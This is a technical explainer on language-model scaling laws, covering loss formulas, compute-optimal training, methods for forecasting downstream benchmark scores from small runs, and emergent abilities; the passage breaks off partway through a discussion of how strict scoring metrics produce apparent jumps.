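# Scaling laws for the downstream capabilities of language models, and how the origin of training data affects them

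## What scaling laws predict, and what forecasters want to know

A scaling law is a formula that forecasts how well a language model will predict text, given its size, the amount of text it is trained on, and the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers train many small models, measure how well each one predicts text, and fit a curve to the results. Developers use the curve in place of experiments at the largest size, because they can usually afford to train a model that large only once.

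Forecasters of AI progress usually want to know how well a future model will do on an exam, a programming job or a piece of research, rather than how well it will predict text. Scaling laws for text prediction are relevant, but several steps connect it to performance on these tasks, and the origin of the training text can alter each step.

### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A language model handles text in tokens, which are short pieces such as common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. The training text for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,257. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run a huge body of text through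 the model and adjust its parameters (the numbers inside the network) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Post-training is everything they do afterwards to shape or draw out abilities.

The score in pretraining is the cross-entropy loss, or loss for short, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. If a model gave four correct tokens in a row probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8, the negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 1.15. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which puts the same measurement on another scale. Here it is about 3.2, so the model did as well as an even guess among 3.2 tokens.

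No model can reach a loss of 0 on ordinary text, because several continuations are often reasonable. Similarly, the best possible predictor of fair coin tosses gives each result a probability of one half, and its loss is 0.69 no matter how large the model is. Researchers call the part of the loss that no model could remove the irreducible loss, or the entropy of the text. Nobody knows its value for natural language, and researchers can only estimate it from how measured losses level off.

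### Two formulas for the loss

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. With plenty of text available, the loss depended on the number of parameters N as a power law, and with a large model it depended in the same way on the number of tokens D:

L(N) = (N₀/N)^0.076 and L(D) = (D₀/D)^0.095

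N₀ and D₀ are constants that depend on how the text is cut into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The exponents carry the information. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, so it takes off about 5%. A single formula joins the two cases, with slightly different constants:

L(N, D) = [(N₀/N)^0.74 + D₀/D]^0.103

The first term depends only on the model's size and the second only on the amount of text. Each vanishes as its quantity grows without limit, leaving the other to set the loss. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss had to flatten out above zero, but they saw no sign of this in their measurements, so they left the floor out of the formula.

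Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put it in. They trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters at DeepMind and fitted this formula, which has become the usual one:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which an ideal predictor would reach on this kind of text. A/N^α is the loss added by limiting the model to N parameters, the gap between the ideal predictor and the best network of that size. B/D^β is the loss added by limited training, the gap between that best network and the one produced by a single pass over D tokens. The constants E, A, B, α and β are fitted. Theory for much simpler networks suggests exponents of about one half, but the fitted exponents are closer to one third.

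The shape of the formula is a modeling choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep-learning theory, calls such laws local empirical models, since different experiments give different slopes. *Skaling* (2026) combines Hoffmann's separate exponents with Kaplan's way of joining the two terms. On one large grid of training runs, this combination roughly halved the error inside the fitted range but hardly changed it for the most distant extrapolations, which are what forecasters care about.

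The laws also describe only well-tuned models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many training settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each size. No law was visible with four settings per size, and the fit became accurate only with 256.

### How to spend a compute budget

Compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in training, ties N and D together. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much again. That gives 6N operations per token and a total of

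C ≈ 6ND

For a fixed budget C, a model twice as large can therefore see only half as much text. The compute-optimal model is the one whose split between N and D gives the lowest loss. If one replaces D by C/6N in Hoffmann's formula and looks for the minimum, the condition is

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At that point a 1% larger model and 1% more text would lower the loss equally, so there is nothing to gain by trading one for the other. Solving for N and D shows that the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best amount of text as C^(α/(α+β)). When these go back into the formula, both penalties turn out to shrink at the same rate:

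L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

So the loss of a compute-optimal model, minus the irreducible loss, is a power law in compute alone. If α and β are nearly equal, the number of parameters and the number of training tokens should each grow roughly as the square root of compute.

For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues had advised a model 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times the text, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues advised about 3.2 times of each. The recommendations differ partly because Kaplan's runs all shared one schedule for lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment). The loss measured partway through a run was therefore higher than it would have been in a run planned for that length, which made short training look less effective than it is. According to later work cited by Lourie and colleagues, the way researchers counted parameters and tuned small models also contributed.

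Hoffmann and colleagues tested their recipe at full scale by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources.

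### What ten times the compute buys

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the coordinates and colours of a scatter plot and fitted the formula again. Their constants matched the points far better. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of its lead researchers confirmed, and the paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, enough to shift the text penalty by about 13%. The old constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, at odds with Chinchilla itself, while the new ones imply about 20. The corrected law is

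L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Suppose a developer has 6 × 10²³ operations, close to Chinchilla's compute budget, so N times D must equal 10²³. The balance condition gives a model of about 74 billion parameters and 1.36 trillion tokens, very near what DeepMind chose. The size penalty is then 0.080 and the text penalty 0.076, and the loss is 1.973. The compute exponent is 0.3478 × 0.3658 / 0.7136, or 0.178, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by 10^−0.178, or 0.66.

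| Compute (FLOP) | Best model size | Best amount of text | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²² | 23 billion | 0.44 trillion tokens | 2.053 | 7.79 |
| 6 × 10²³ | 74 billion | 1.36 trillion tokens | 1.973 | 7.19 |
| 6 × 10²⁴ | 240 billion | 4.2 trillion tokens | 1.921 | 6.83 |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | 780 billion | 12.8 trillion tokens | 1.886 | 6.59 |
| No limit | | | 1.817 | 6.15 |

Under Chinchilla's scaling law, training with ten times the compute used for Chinchilla lowers the loss by 0.053, less than 3%, and another tenfold increase lowers it by a further 0.035. Halving the distance to the floor takes about 49 times the compute. Kaplan's law for compute has an exponent of 0.050 and no floor, so it predicts that the loss falls by 11% with every tenfold increase. The two curves are hard to tell apart far from the floor but give very different forecasts near it.

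The floor is also the least certain number in the table. It rose from 1.69 in the original fit to 1.82 in the corrected one, although both fits used largely the same runs. That change is more than twice the gain from ten times the compute. When Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to independent samples of small runs, the curves agreed near the data but their floors varied widely. The best split between parameters and tokens also becomes less certain further from the data. At 10²⁶ operations, the corrected fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

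### Why a forecast of loss is not a forecast of ability

In 2021 a group of 73 competitive forecasters predicted the best score that any model would reach on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. Their average forecast was 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023. Chinchilla scored 67.6% in March 2022, above both forecasts. Gopher, which was trained with at least as much compute, scored 60.0%. On one standard set of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla's perplexity was 7.16 and Gopher's was 7.75, a difference of about 0.08 in loss. The formula for L(N, D) predicts loss, but it doesn't show how much a given drop in loss will raise a model's MMLU score.

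That rate also differs from task to task. Between the same two models, accuracy rose from 71.6% to 82.3% on RACE-h, a test of reading comprehension, and from 24.5% to 31.5% on a set of factual questions answered from memory. It rose by less than two points on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and fell in four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics. Gopher and Chinchilla differed slightly in training method and mix of text as well as in size, so the lower loss doesn't account for all of these changes.

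The average loss over all tokens hides differences in skills such as logic or chemistry. Most tokens in a large body of text have little to do with either, and a model can lower its average loss a good deal by predicting only those tokens better. As the loss falls, some task scores stay flat and then jump, a pattern researchers call emergent abilities. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which fits a neural network to the results of past training runs, still treats predicting downstream scaling (the growth of scores on tasks after pretraining) as an unsolved problem.

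Post-training adds a further gap because, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out, it can raise task scores without any change in pretraining compute. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post that reports the company's own loss figures, gives the example of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This does not improve perplexity but greatly increases what a model can do.

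In the same post, OpenAI argues that the loss is still worth watching. Perplexity fell steadily as models progressed from GPT-2's coherent paragraphs to present-day results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects that near the unknown floor, smaller falls will accompany larger gains in ability. If that is right, the shrinking steps in the table above understate the gains in ability from more compute. Lourie and colleagues defend the loss more narrowly. Models trained on the same text to the same loss tend to have similar abilities, whatever their size or design, so a researcher can use the loss to choose between designs, but only if the training text stays the same.

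### Data provenance

Data provenance means where training text comes from, and it has four aspects: the source and subject of the text, its age, how developers filtered it, and whether people or models wrote it. WebText2, the collection that Kaplan and colleagues used, illustrates all four. It consisted of web pages to which users of the discussion site Reddit had linked, so its subjects were whatever those users found worth sharing. The links ran up to October 2018. Each link needed at least 3 karma, Reddit's measure of approval, as a rough sign that people had found the page interesting or useful. The collection closed before language models that write fluent prose were in wide use, so people must have written nearly all of it, which can't be assumed of web pages from 2026.

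Neither formula has a variable for the origin or quality of the training text. D counts every token equally, whether it comes from legal prose or spam. The effect of origin appears only in the fitted constants, so a scaling law applies only to the kind of text on which researchers fitted it, as Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) stress in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) argues that existing laws generally assume text of fixed quality, and proposes adding a variable for quality.

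Some results hold across different kinds of text. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and on code from GitHub. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.50 on C4 and 0.53 on code, against 0.49 on their usual mixture, so the advice to increase model size and training text in equal proportion still held. The loss itself, however, varies widely with the text. Measured in bits per byte, which does not depend on how the text is split into tokens, Chinchilla's loss was 0.34 on GitHub code, 0.86 on comments from the technology forum Hacker News and 1.11 on a set of mathematics problems. A loss figure therefore means little unless we know which text it was measured on.

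### From compute to a task score

A forecast of ability has to pass through a chain of four stages:

data and compute → pretraining loss → downstream loss → task score

Scaling laws cover the first step in forecasting capabilities, which is predicting a model's loss from its parameter count N and the number of training tokens D. The origin of the training data affects the constants in these laws, so the same N and D can give a different loss when the training text is different.

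The second link goes from the loss on general text to the loss on a downstream task, which is a task researchers test the model on after pretraining. Brandfonbrener and colleagues measure this loss on multiple-choice questions by rewriting each question as a sentence to complete and taking the model's loss on the correct answer. The origin of the training data matters here in a second way, because two models with the same pretraining loss may have trained on text that prepared one of them better for the task.

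The last step converts downstream loss into the number that people quote, usually accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question a probability of 0.05 and a wrong answer 0.3. If a larger model raises the right answer to 0.2 and leaves the wrong one at 0.3, the downstream loss on that question falls from 3.0 to 1.6, but accuracy on it stays at zero until the right answer is more probable than the wrong one.

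## Predicting a task score from small training runs

To predict how a large model will score on a task, a developer can train small models on the same text, test them, and extend the trend. Most published methods first forecast the large model's loss from its compute, then convert that loss into a score using a curve fitted to the small models. A method that researchers at Apple proposed in December 2025 predicts the score directly from compute.

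*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that pretraining loss predicted task scores better than compute did. It plotted the scores of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters at many points during training. Against compute, the three models followed separate curves on most tasks. For Pythia, a family of open models, the points from every size fell on a single curve when plotted against loss, on all six tasks tested. A curve from loss to score can therefore be fitted to models of any size, including partly trained ones, since they already have both a loss and a score.

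### From compute to loss to average error

In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three corpora: C4, RefinedWeb (another filtered collection of web pages) and RedPajama (a public mixture of sources). They measured every model's loss on the same held-out C4 text.

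They also wanted their law to cover over-training, which means training a model on more text than is compute-optimal. Over-training wastes some compute during training, but the resulting model is smaller and so needs less compute to run. Chinchilla had 20 training tokens per parameter, while the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 had 290.

To describe both cases with one formula, Gadre and colleagues rewrote Hoffmann's law in terms of compute C and the number of tokens per parameter, M = D/N. Because C = 6ND, the model size is N = √(C/6M) and the amount of text is D = √(CM/6). They assumed that the exponents α and β are equal and wrote η for half their value. Substituting gives

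L(C, M) = E + (a·M^η + b·M^−η) · C^−η

The constants a and b absorb A, B and the factor of 6. If M is fixed, the bracket is constant, and the loss above the floor is a power law in compute. Changing M shifts the curve up or down without changing its exponent. The measurements agreed with this over most of the range, but models with only 5 tokens per parameter did not follow the trend.

The link from loss to task performance is an exponential curve:

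Err(L) = ε − k·e^(−γL)

Err is the share of questions a model gets wrong, averaged over 17 tasks, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. A simple case shows why an exponential is plausible. Suppose a task counts an answer as correct only if the model produces the right ℓ tokens. If the model gives each correct token a typical probability of e^(−L), it gets all of them right with probability e^(−ℓL), so its error is 1 − e^(−ℓL). This is the formula above with ε = 1, k = 1 and γ = ℓ. Gadre and colleagues left all three constants free so that the curve could fit an average over many kinds of tasks.

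Fitting the loss law took five small runs, the largest with 411 million parameters, and a total of about 100 hours on one A100 GPU. Fitting the error curve took a sixth run with 1.4 billion parameters, which raised the total to about 1,000 hours. These totals exclude an earlier search over 435 small models for good training settings.

### A forecast worked through both steps

For models trained on RedPajama, the published constants give

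L = 1.84 + (212·M^0.136 + 367·M^−0.136) · C^−0.136

Err = 0.857 − 2.21·e^(−0.715L)

A model with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion training tokens has M = 20 and C = 5.7 × 10²¹. Then 20^0.136 is 1.503 and its inverse is 0.665, so the bracket is 318.6 + 244.2 = 562.8. Multiplying this by the compute factor, 0.00110, gives 0.619, and adding the floor gives a loss of 2.459.

In the second step, e^(−0.715 × 2.459) is 0.172. Multiplying by 2.21 and subtracting from 0.857 gives an average error of 0.476, so the model should answer about 52% of the questions correctly. The same arithmetic gives forecasts for other runs:

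| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Forecast loss | Forecast average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, 900 billion tokens | 7.6 × 10²¹ | 2.541 | 49.8% |
| 6.9 billion parameters, 138 billion tokens | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 2.459 | 47.6% |
| 22 billion parameters, 436 billion tokens | 5.7 × 10²² | 2.292 | 42.8% |
| No limit | | 1.840 | 26.4% |

The over-trained model in the top row is one fifth the size of the one below it, but it uses a third more compute and still ends with a higher loss. At 20 tokens per parameter, using ten times the compute lowers the average error by 4.8 points.

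An error in the predicted loss causes an error in the predicted score. Near a loss of 2.459, a change of 0.01 in the loss changes the average error by 0.27 points. The loss forecast for this model was off by 0.7%, or about 0.017, which shifts the predicted average error by half a point. That shift is about 1% of the error rate, or 1.4 times the relative mistake in the loss. Misjudging the training compute by about 23% would cause a loss error of the same size.

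This harms the forecast more at high compute, where the forecast depends on the loss floor E. If E were 1.74 instead of 1.84, the predicted average error with unlimited compute would be 22% instead of 26%.

### Averages against single tasks

Gadre and colleagues compared their forecasts with real runs. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the predicted average error was off by 0.05% of the measured value when the model was trained on RedPajama, 0.14% on C4 and 2.94% on RefinedWeb. For the over-trained model in the table, the gap was 3.6%, or just under two percentage points. The forecast ranking of nine of the larger models was also nearly right, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

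The 0.05% gap was partly luck, and the forecasts are less certain than it suggests because they depend heavily on one of the six runs. When the researchers left out the run with 1.4 billion parameters and fitted the error curve to the other five, the gap rose from 0.05% to 10.64% (about five points) for RedPajama and from 2.94% to 15.79% for RefinedWeb.

Scores on single tasks were much harder to predict. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test, the forecast error rate was off by 26% in relative terms for RedPajama and by about 80% for the other two corpora. Leaving out the 1.4-billion-parameter run had made the forecasts of the averages much worse, but it cut the relative error on HellaSwag for RefinedWeb from 82% to 6.5%. The curves for individual tasks were evidently too unstable to trust, and the averages were probably easier to predict because errors in opposite directions cancelled.

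The choice of tasks also helped. Gadre and colleagues kept the 17 of 46 tasks on which at least one 154-million-parameter model scored 10 points above chance. The average gap over all 46 was still below 3%, though Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) judged in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that only 18 of the 46 improve smoothly and predictably as the loss falls.

### Model ladders

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) forecasts the scores of two OLMo 2 models on individual tasks. One model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and the other has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion. The forecasts are based on a "ladder" of 16 smaller models with the same design and the same mixture of text. The ladder has four model sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each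 trained with 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. Training all 16 took less than 1% of the compute used for the two larger models.

The main change was to replace the general loss with the downstream loss on each task. Bhagia and colleagues took the model's loss on the text of the correct answer and divided it by the answer's length in bytes. They found that Hoffmann's formula for the pretraining loss also fits the downstream loss, with different constants for each task. An S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, then turns downstream loss into accuracy:

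Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The fitted a is negative, so accuracy is near 100% when the loss is low and falls towards chance as the loss rises. L₀ is the loss at the middle of the drop, and k sets how steep the drop is. Meta had used the same curve to forecast one task for its Llama 3 models. The 16 runs gave about 1,400 pairs of loss and accuracy for fitting each sigmoid, because the pairs also came from partly trained models.

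The forecasts for both targets came within about two points of the measured accuracy on four of the eight tasks: MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA (practical knowledge of physical objects) and Social IQa (everyday social situations). Averaged over all eight tasks, the forecasts missed by 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger.

The worst forecasts were for ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. The ladder predicted that the smaller target model would answer about 51% of them correctly, but the model answered about 61.5%. The errors of the two steps add up to almost exactly this gap. The first step predicted a downstream loss that was 7.0% too high. With the published constants, the sigmoid falls by about 1.1 points for every 0.01 increase in loss in that region, so this error lowered the predicted accuracy by five to six points. The second step, the sigmoid, would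 have underestimated accuracy by 7.6%, or 4.7 points, even with the true loss.

Errors in the two steps can also cancel. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the loss forecast was off by 11.4%, but the forecast of final accuracy was off by only 1.8%. Bhagia and colleagues left BoolQ out of their main eight tasks because its results were noisy.

An error in predicted loss matters more when the curve relating loss to accuracy is steeper. At their steepest, the fitted sigmoids change by 2.3 points of accuracy per 0.01 of loss for HellaSwag and by half a point for CommonsenseQA, another common-sense test. HellaSwag accuracy was still easy to forecast, because its downstream loss was predictable to within about 1%. For CommonsenseQA, the loss forecast for the smaller target model was off by 11.7%, but the accuracy forecast was off by only 4.2% because the curve is flatter.

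Bhagia and colleagues also tried a version of the downstream loss that takes account of the wrong answers. This should be a better guide to accuracy, which depends on whether the right answer scores higher than the wrong ones. Its true value did predict accuracy slightly better on average, but it varied so little between models that small errors in predicting it led to much larger errors in predicted accuracy. On PIQA, where each question has two options, a loss of 0.69 corresponds to random guessing, and a loss of 0.65 corresponded to 83% accuracy. For the larger target model, an error of 0.6% in this loss became an error of 2.9% in the score.

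For the smaller target model, predictions from the general loss on C4 text, which Gadre and colleagues had used, were off by about two points on average, compared with nearly four for the downstream loss. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend the downstream loss because it was more accurate on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have far more questions than the other six tasks and so give the most reliable test. They also doubt that loss on web pages would work as well for tasks on unrelated subjects.

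Forecasts from a ladder tended to be worse for tasks whose downstream loss was noisier across the last ten checkpoints of a small model. The correlation between this noise and the error of the sigmoid step was 0.82 for the smaller target, and a developer can measure the noise before training the large model. Cutting the ladder's compute from 3.2% of the smaller target's to 0.1% raised the error on MMLU from 1.3% to about 12%, and adding larger models to the ladder helped more than training the same ones for longer. Forecasts from the same 16 runs for a model with 32 billion parameters were within three points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa, but the other errors grew.

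A more serious limit of the ladder is that it depends on the question format. In these experiments, the model's answer was the option whose text had the lowest loss. Exams more often list the options and ask for a letter. Models with fewer than several billion parameters do no better than chance in that format, so a ladder of small models gives nothing to fit. Bhagia and colleagues could forecast MMLU scores in this format to within half a point, but only by using the target model's own training record, from the first half of the run for the smaller target and the first quarter for the larger.

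### Several losses in place of one

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, also predict pretraining loss from compute, then a score from the loss. They fit the loss law to small, fully trained models. To relate loss to score, they use partly trained models, but only those that already score above chance, because scores at chance don't indicate how the score will rise. Using models of up to 3 billion parameters, they predicted the scores of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to within 5% and 10%, respectively. Predicting scores directly from compute was clearly less accurate.

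A single loss figure is a poor summary when a developer is still deciding how much code, web text or mathematics to include. Chen and colleagues therefore extended the method to mixtures. Their power law takes the compute spent on each source of text and predicts a separate loss for each domain. In outline, with C₁ to C_m as the compute spent on m sources and L₁ to L_n as the losses on n domains, the two steps are

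(C₁, …, C_m) → (L₁, …, L_n) → score

No simple formula links several losses to one score, so a small two-layer neural network learns the link from the results of small models. Using one model with 3 billion parameters trained on a single data mixture, plus a series of smaller models, the method forecast the scores of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters trained on other mixtures. On most benchmarks, the forecasts were within 10% of the actual scores. Few other methods use the origin of the text as an input.

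### Straight from compute to accuracy

Each added step is another place to make a mistake. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the steps in between do more harm than good. They propose a law with two constants for each benchmark:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy and C is compute, with the number of tokens per parameter fixed at 20. The law has no floor because a perfect model would have Q = 1, making −log Q zero. For multiple-choice tasks, the researchers first rescale accuracy so that chance becomes zero. With four options, chance is 25%, so an accuracy of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.60.

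The logarithm gives the S-shape that real scores often show. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q, and a model starts at 9% accuracy. The next four tenfold increases raise its accuracy to 30%, 55%, 74% and 86%. Accuracy rises quickly in the middle and slowly near the top, even though −log Q shrinks by the same factor every time.

Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, trained on up to 350 billion tokens. The training text was 75% general web pages, 15% code and 10% mathematics. The twelve benchmarks included multiple-choice questions, factual recall, school mathematics problems and short programming tasks. They tested the law by fitting it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and forecasting the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The forecasts were off by 2.0 points on average, with the smallest error on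 SciQ, a set of science questions (0.5 points), and the largest on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems (5.6 points).

On the same data, a more flexible formula that lets the trend bend was off by 2.5 points on average. It fit the smaller runs more closely, so its extra flexibility probably let it fit some of their noise.

Krajewski and colleagues compared the direct law with two-step methods. The direct law's predictions were off by 1.5 points on average, slightly less than in the benchmark-by-benchmark results. The two-step methods were off by 4.4 points when they used a straight line to map downstream loss to accuracy, and by 4.7 when they used a sigmoid. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger errors to compounding between the steps.

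They also extended the law to other numbers of tokens per parameter by giving parameters and tokens a term each:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

This version's predictions were off by 1.8 points on average when tested on held-out runs, which had more compute or more tokens per parameter than any run used for the fit. Another version predicts the chance that at least one of k attempts at a programming problem succeeds, and its predictions were off by 2.8 points on average.

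Krajewski and colleagues recount that OpenAI had already forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It fitted a power law to the average log pass rate of models trained with a thousandth of the compute, then extended it to GPT-4. But when Bhagia and colleagues tried to predict accuracy from model size and training tokens with a single formula, their average errors were above 30 points.

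The two results may differ because of how many finished models each formula had per constant. Bhagia's one-step formula had seven free constants and only 16 finished models to fit them to, because it could not use unfinished ones. Krajewski and colleagues fitted two constants to dozens of finished models. A direct law is probably better for a developer who can complete many training runs, while a law that predicts loss first lets a developer with few runs get more data from each.

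### Comparing the methods

The reported errors cannot be used to rank the methods, because the tests differ in difficulty. One useful measure of difficulty is how far the forecast extrapolates beyond the largest run in the fit.

| Method | What it predicts from what | Distance of the forecast | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues | Compute and tokens per parameter → general loss → average error | 24 times the compute of the largest run in the fit | 0.05% to 2.9% of the average error rate; up to 82% on a single task |
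| Bhagia and colleagues | Parameters and tokens → downstream loss → accuracy | About 80 and 200 times | 3.8 and 4.2 points, average of eight tasks |
| Chen and colleagues | Compute → general loss → score | 7 and 13 billion parameters, from at most 3 billion | 5% and 10% |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Compute → accuracy | Up to 6.7 times | 1.5 to 2.0 points, average of twelve benchmarks |

The ladder forecasts extrapolate much further than the direct ones. Their average error was still about the same as that of the two-step methods in the Apple comparison, which extrapolated only 6.7 times beyond the fit. Predicting the loss first may therefore reduce accuracy less than that comparison suggests, though the tasks differed. Krajewski and colleagues did not test their law as far out as the ladder forecasts, but OpenAI's similar forecast for HumanEval extrapolated by a factor of about 1,000.

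All four methods are restricted to small and large models that follow one training recipe and, except for Chen's mixtures, use one kind of text. When Krajewski and colleagues repeated their runs on C4 alone, the law still fitted the general tasks, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. The forecasts also leave out anything that post-training adds.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the fixed formula with a neural network. The network takes a model's accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens, and predicts its later accuracy using patterns learned from public models. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic curve, and it also worked on model families that were not in its training data. Because it needs the early part of a model's accuracy record, it can only forecast the accuracy of models that have already been partly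 trained.

### How small the runs can be

Gadre and colleagues searched at length for good settings, then trained models with 11 million or more parameters. Lourie and colleagues, in *Small-Scale Experiments*, went down to 4 million, a size that trains in under an hour on one graphics processor. With 16 configurations of the hyperparameters (the training settings that developers choose in advance) at each size, the fit was unreliable. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly to larger models. Using 256 was enough to accurately forecast the score of a model with 268 million parameters.

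Small models need so much tuning because good settings are rare for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Lourie and colleagues express this as an effective number of hyperparameters, γ, which measures how many settings matter near the best configuration. After n random tries, the expected distance from the best loss shrinks roughly as n^(−2/γ). With 256 tries, the distance is 1/16 of what it would be after one try if γ is 4, and less than 1/60,000 if γ is 1. They found that γ falls towards 1 as models grow, so larger models need fewer tries to get close to their best loss.

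Other choices mattered less than tuning. Including or excluding the parameters in the tables that convert tokens into numbers made little difference, although earlier studies had disagreed about which to do. Lowering the learning rate during each run, however, cut the squared error of the forecast by 98%.

The search takes little compute compared with a large run, because compute grows with the square of model size when the amount of training text grows in proportion to the model. One run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million. Training 256 configurations at each of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters would therefore take about a third of the compute of a single billion-parameter run.

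These reductions in compute apply to the loss law but not to scores. A model with 4 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, uses about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. Krajewski and colleagues used models trained with less than 10¹⁷ operations to measure the score from pure guessing on multiple-choice tasks. Gadre and colleagues needed far more compute for a reliable error curve than for a reliable loss law. A developer can learn a good deal about loss from runs that take an hour, but measuring how loss relates to score requires models large enough to do the task at all.

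Even a well-tuned loss law becomes unreliable far from its data. Lourie and colleagues found this when they compared two places to put a transformer's normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the model in a steady range. They fitted laws to models with 4 and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. Pre-norm, now the usual design, did better than the older post-norm design at every size where the law was reliable. When each design had its own fitted loss floor, the curves crossed somewhere beyond the tested sizes and post-norm came out ahead. When the two designs shared a floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. The forecast for very large models therefore depended on an assumption about the floor that could not be checked with the small runs.

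## Why task scores jump, stall or fall as models grow

Many task scores don't improve steadily as the loss falls or compute grows, although the forecasting methods described so far assume they do. Some stay at chance through several tenfold increases in compute and then climb steeply, while others fluctuate or get worse. This makes the step from loss to score the least regular part of a forecast. Researchers disagree about how much of the irregularity comes from the models and how much from how the answers are graded.

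### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and if extending the trend from small models would not have predicted it. The paper gathers dozens of cases from published results. OpenAI's GPT-3 models (2020) scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, such as three-digit addition, until scores jumped at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² training operations. On MMLU, GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models did no better than chance when trained with around 10²² operations, but far better with 3 to 5 × 10²³.

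Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, needed even more compute. GPT-3 and Chinchilla scored no better than chance on it, even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected the model's design or its training objective, and suggested trying a different kind of model at a similar size. Google's PaLM later scored above chance without such a redesign, with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations.

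Techniques can be emergent too, helping only above a certain scale. In the results Wei and colleagues collected, writing out intermediate steps beat answering directly only in models trained with at least about 10²³ operations, and fine-tuning on written instructions worsened models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

The model size at which an ability appears can change. Wei and colleagues expected it to fall with better training data, and it has. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* attributes this to more training tokens and better filtering of the text.

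### How strict marking can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, 2023) argued that most of these jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose a task requires a ten-token answer and gives credit only if every token is right. A model with a loss of L per token gets all ten right with probability e^(−10L), by the same reasoning as for Gadre's error curve. This assumes that its chances on different tokens are independent, which is only roughly true. In the table, each model is ten times larger than the one above it and has half the loss per token.

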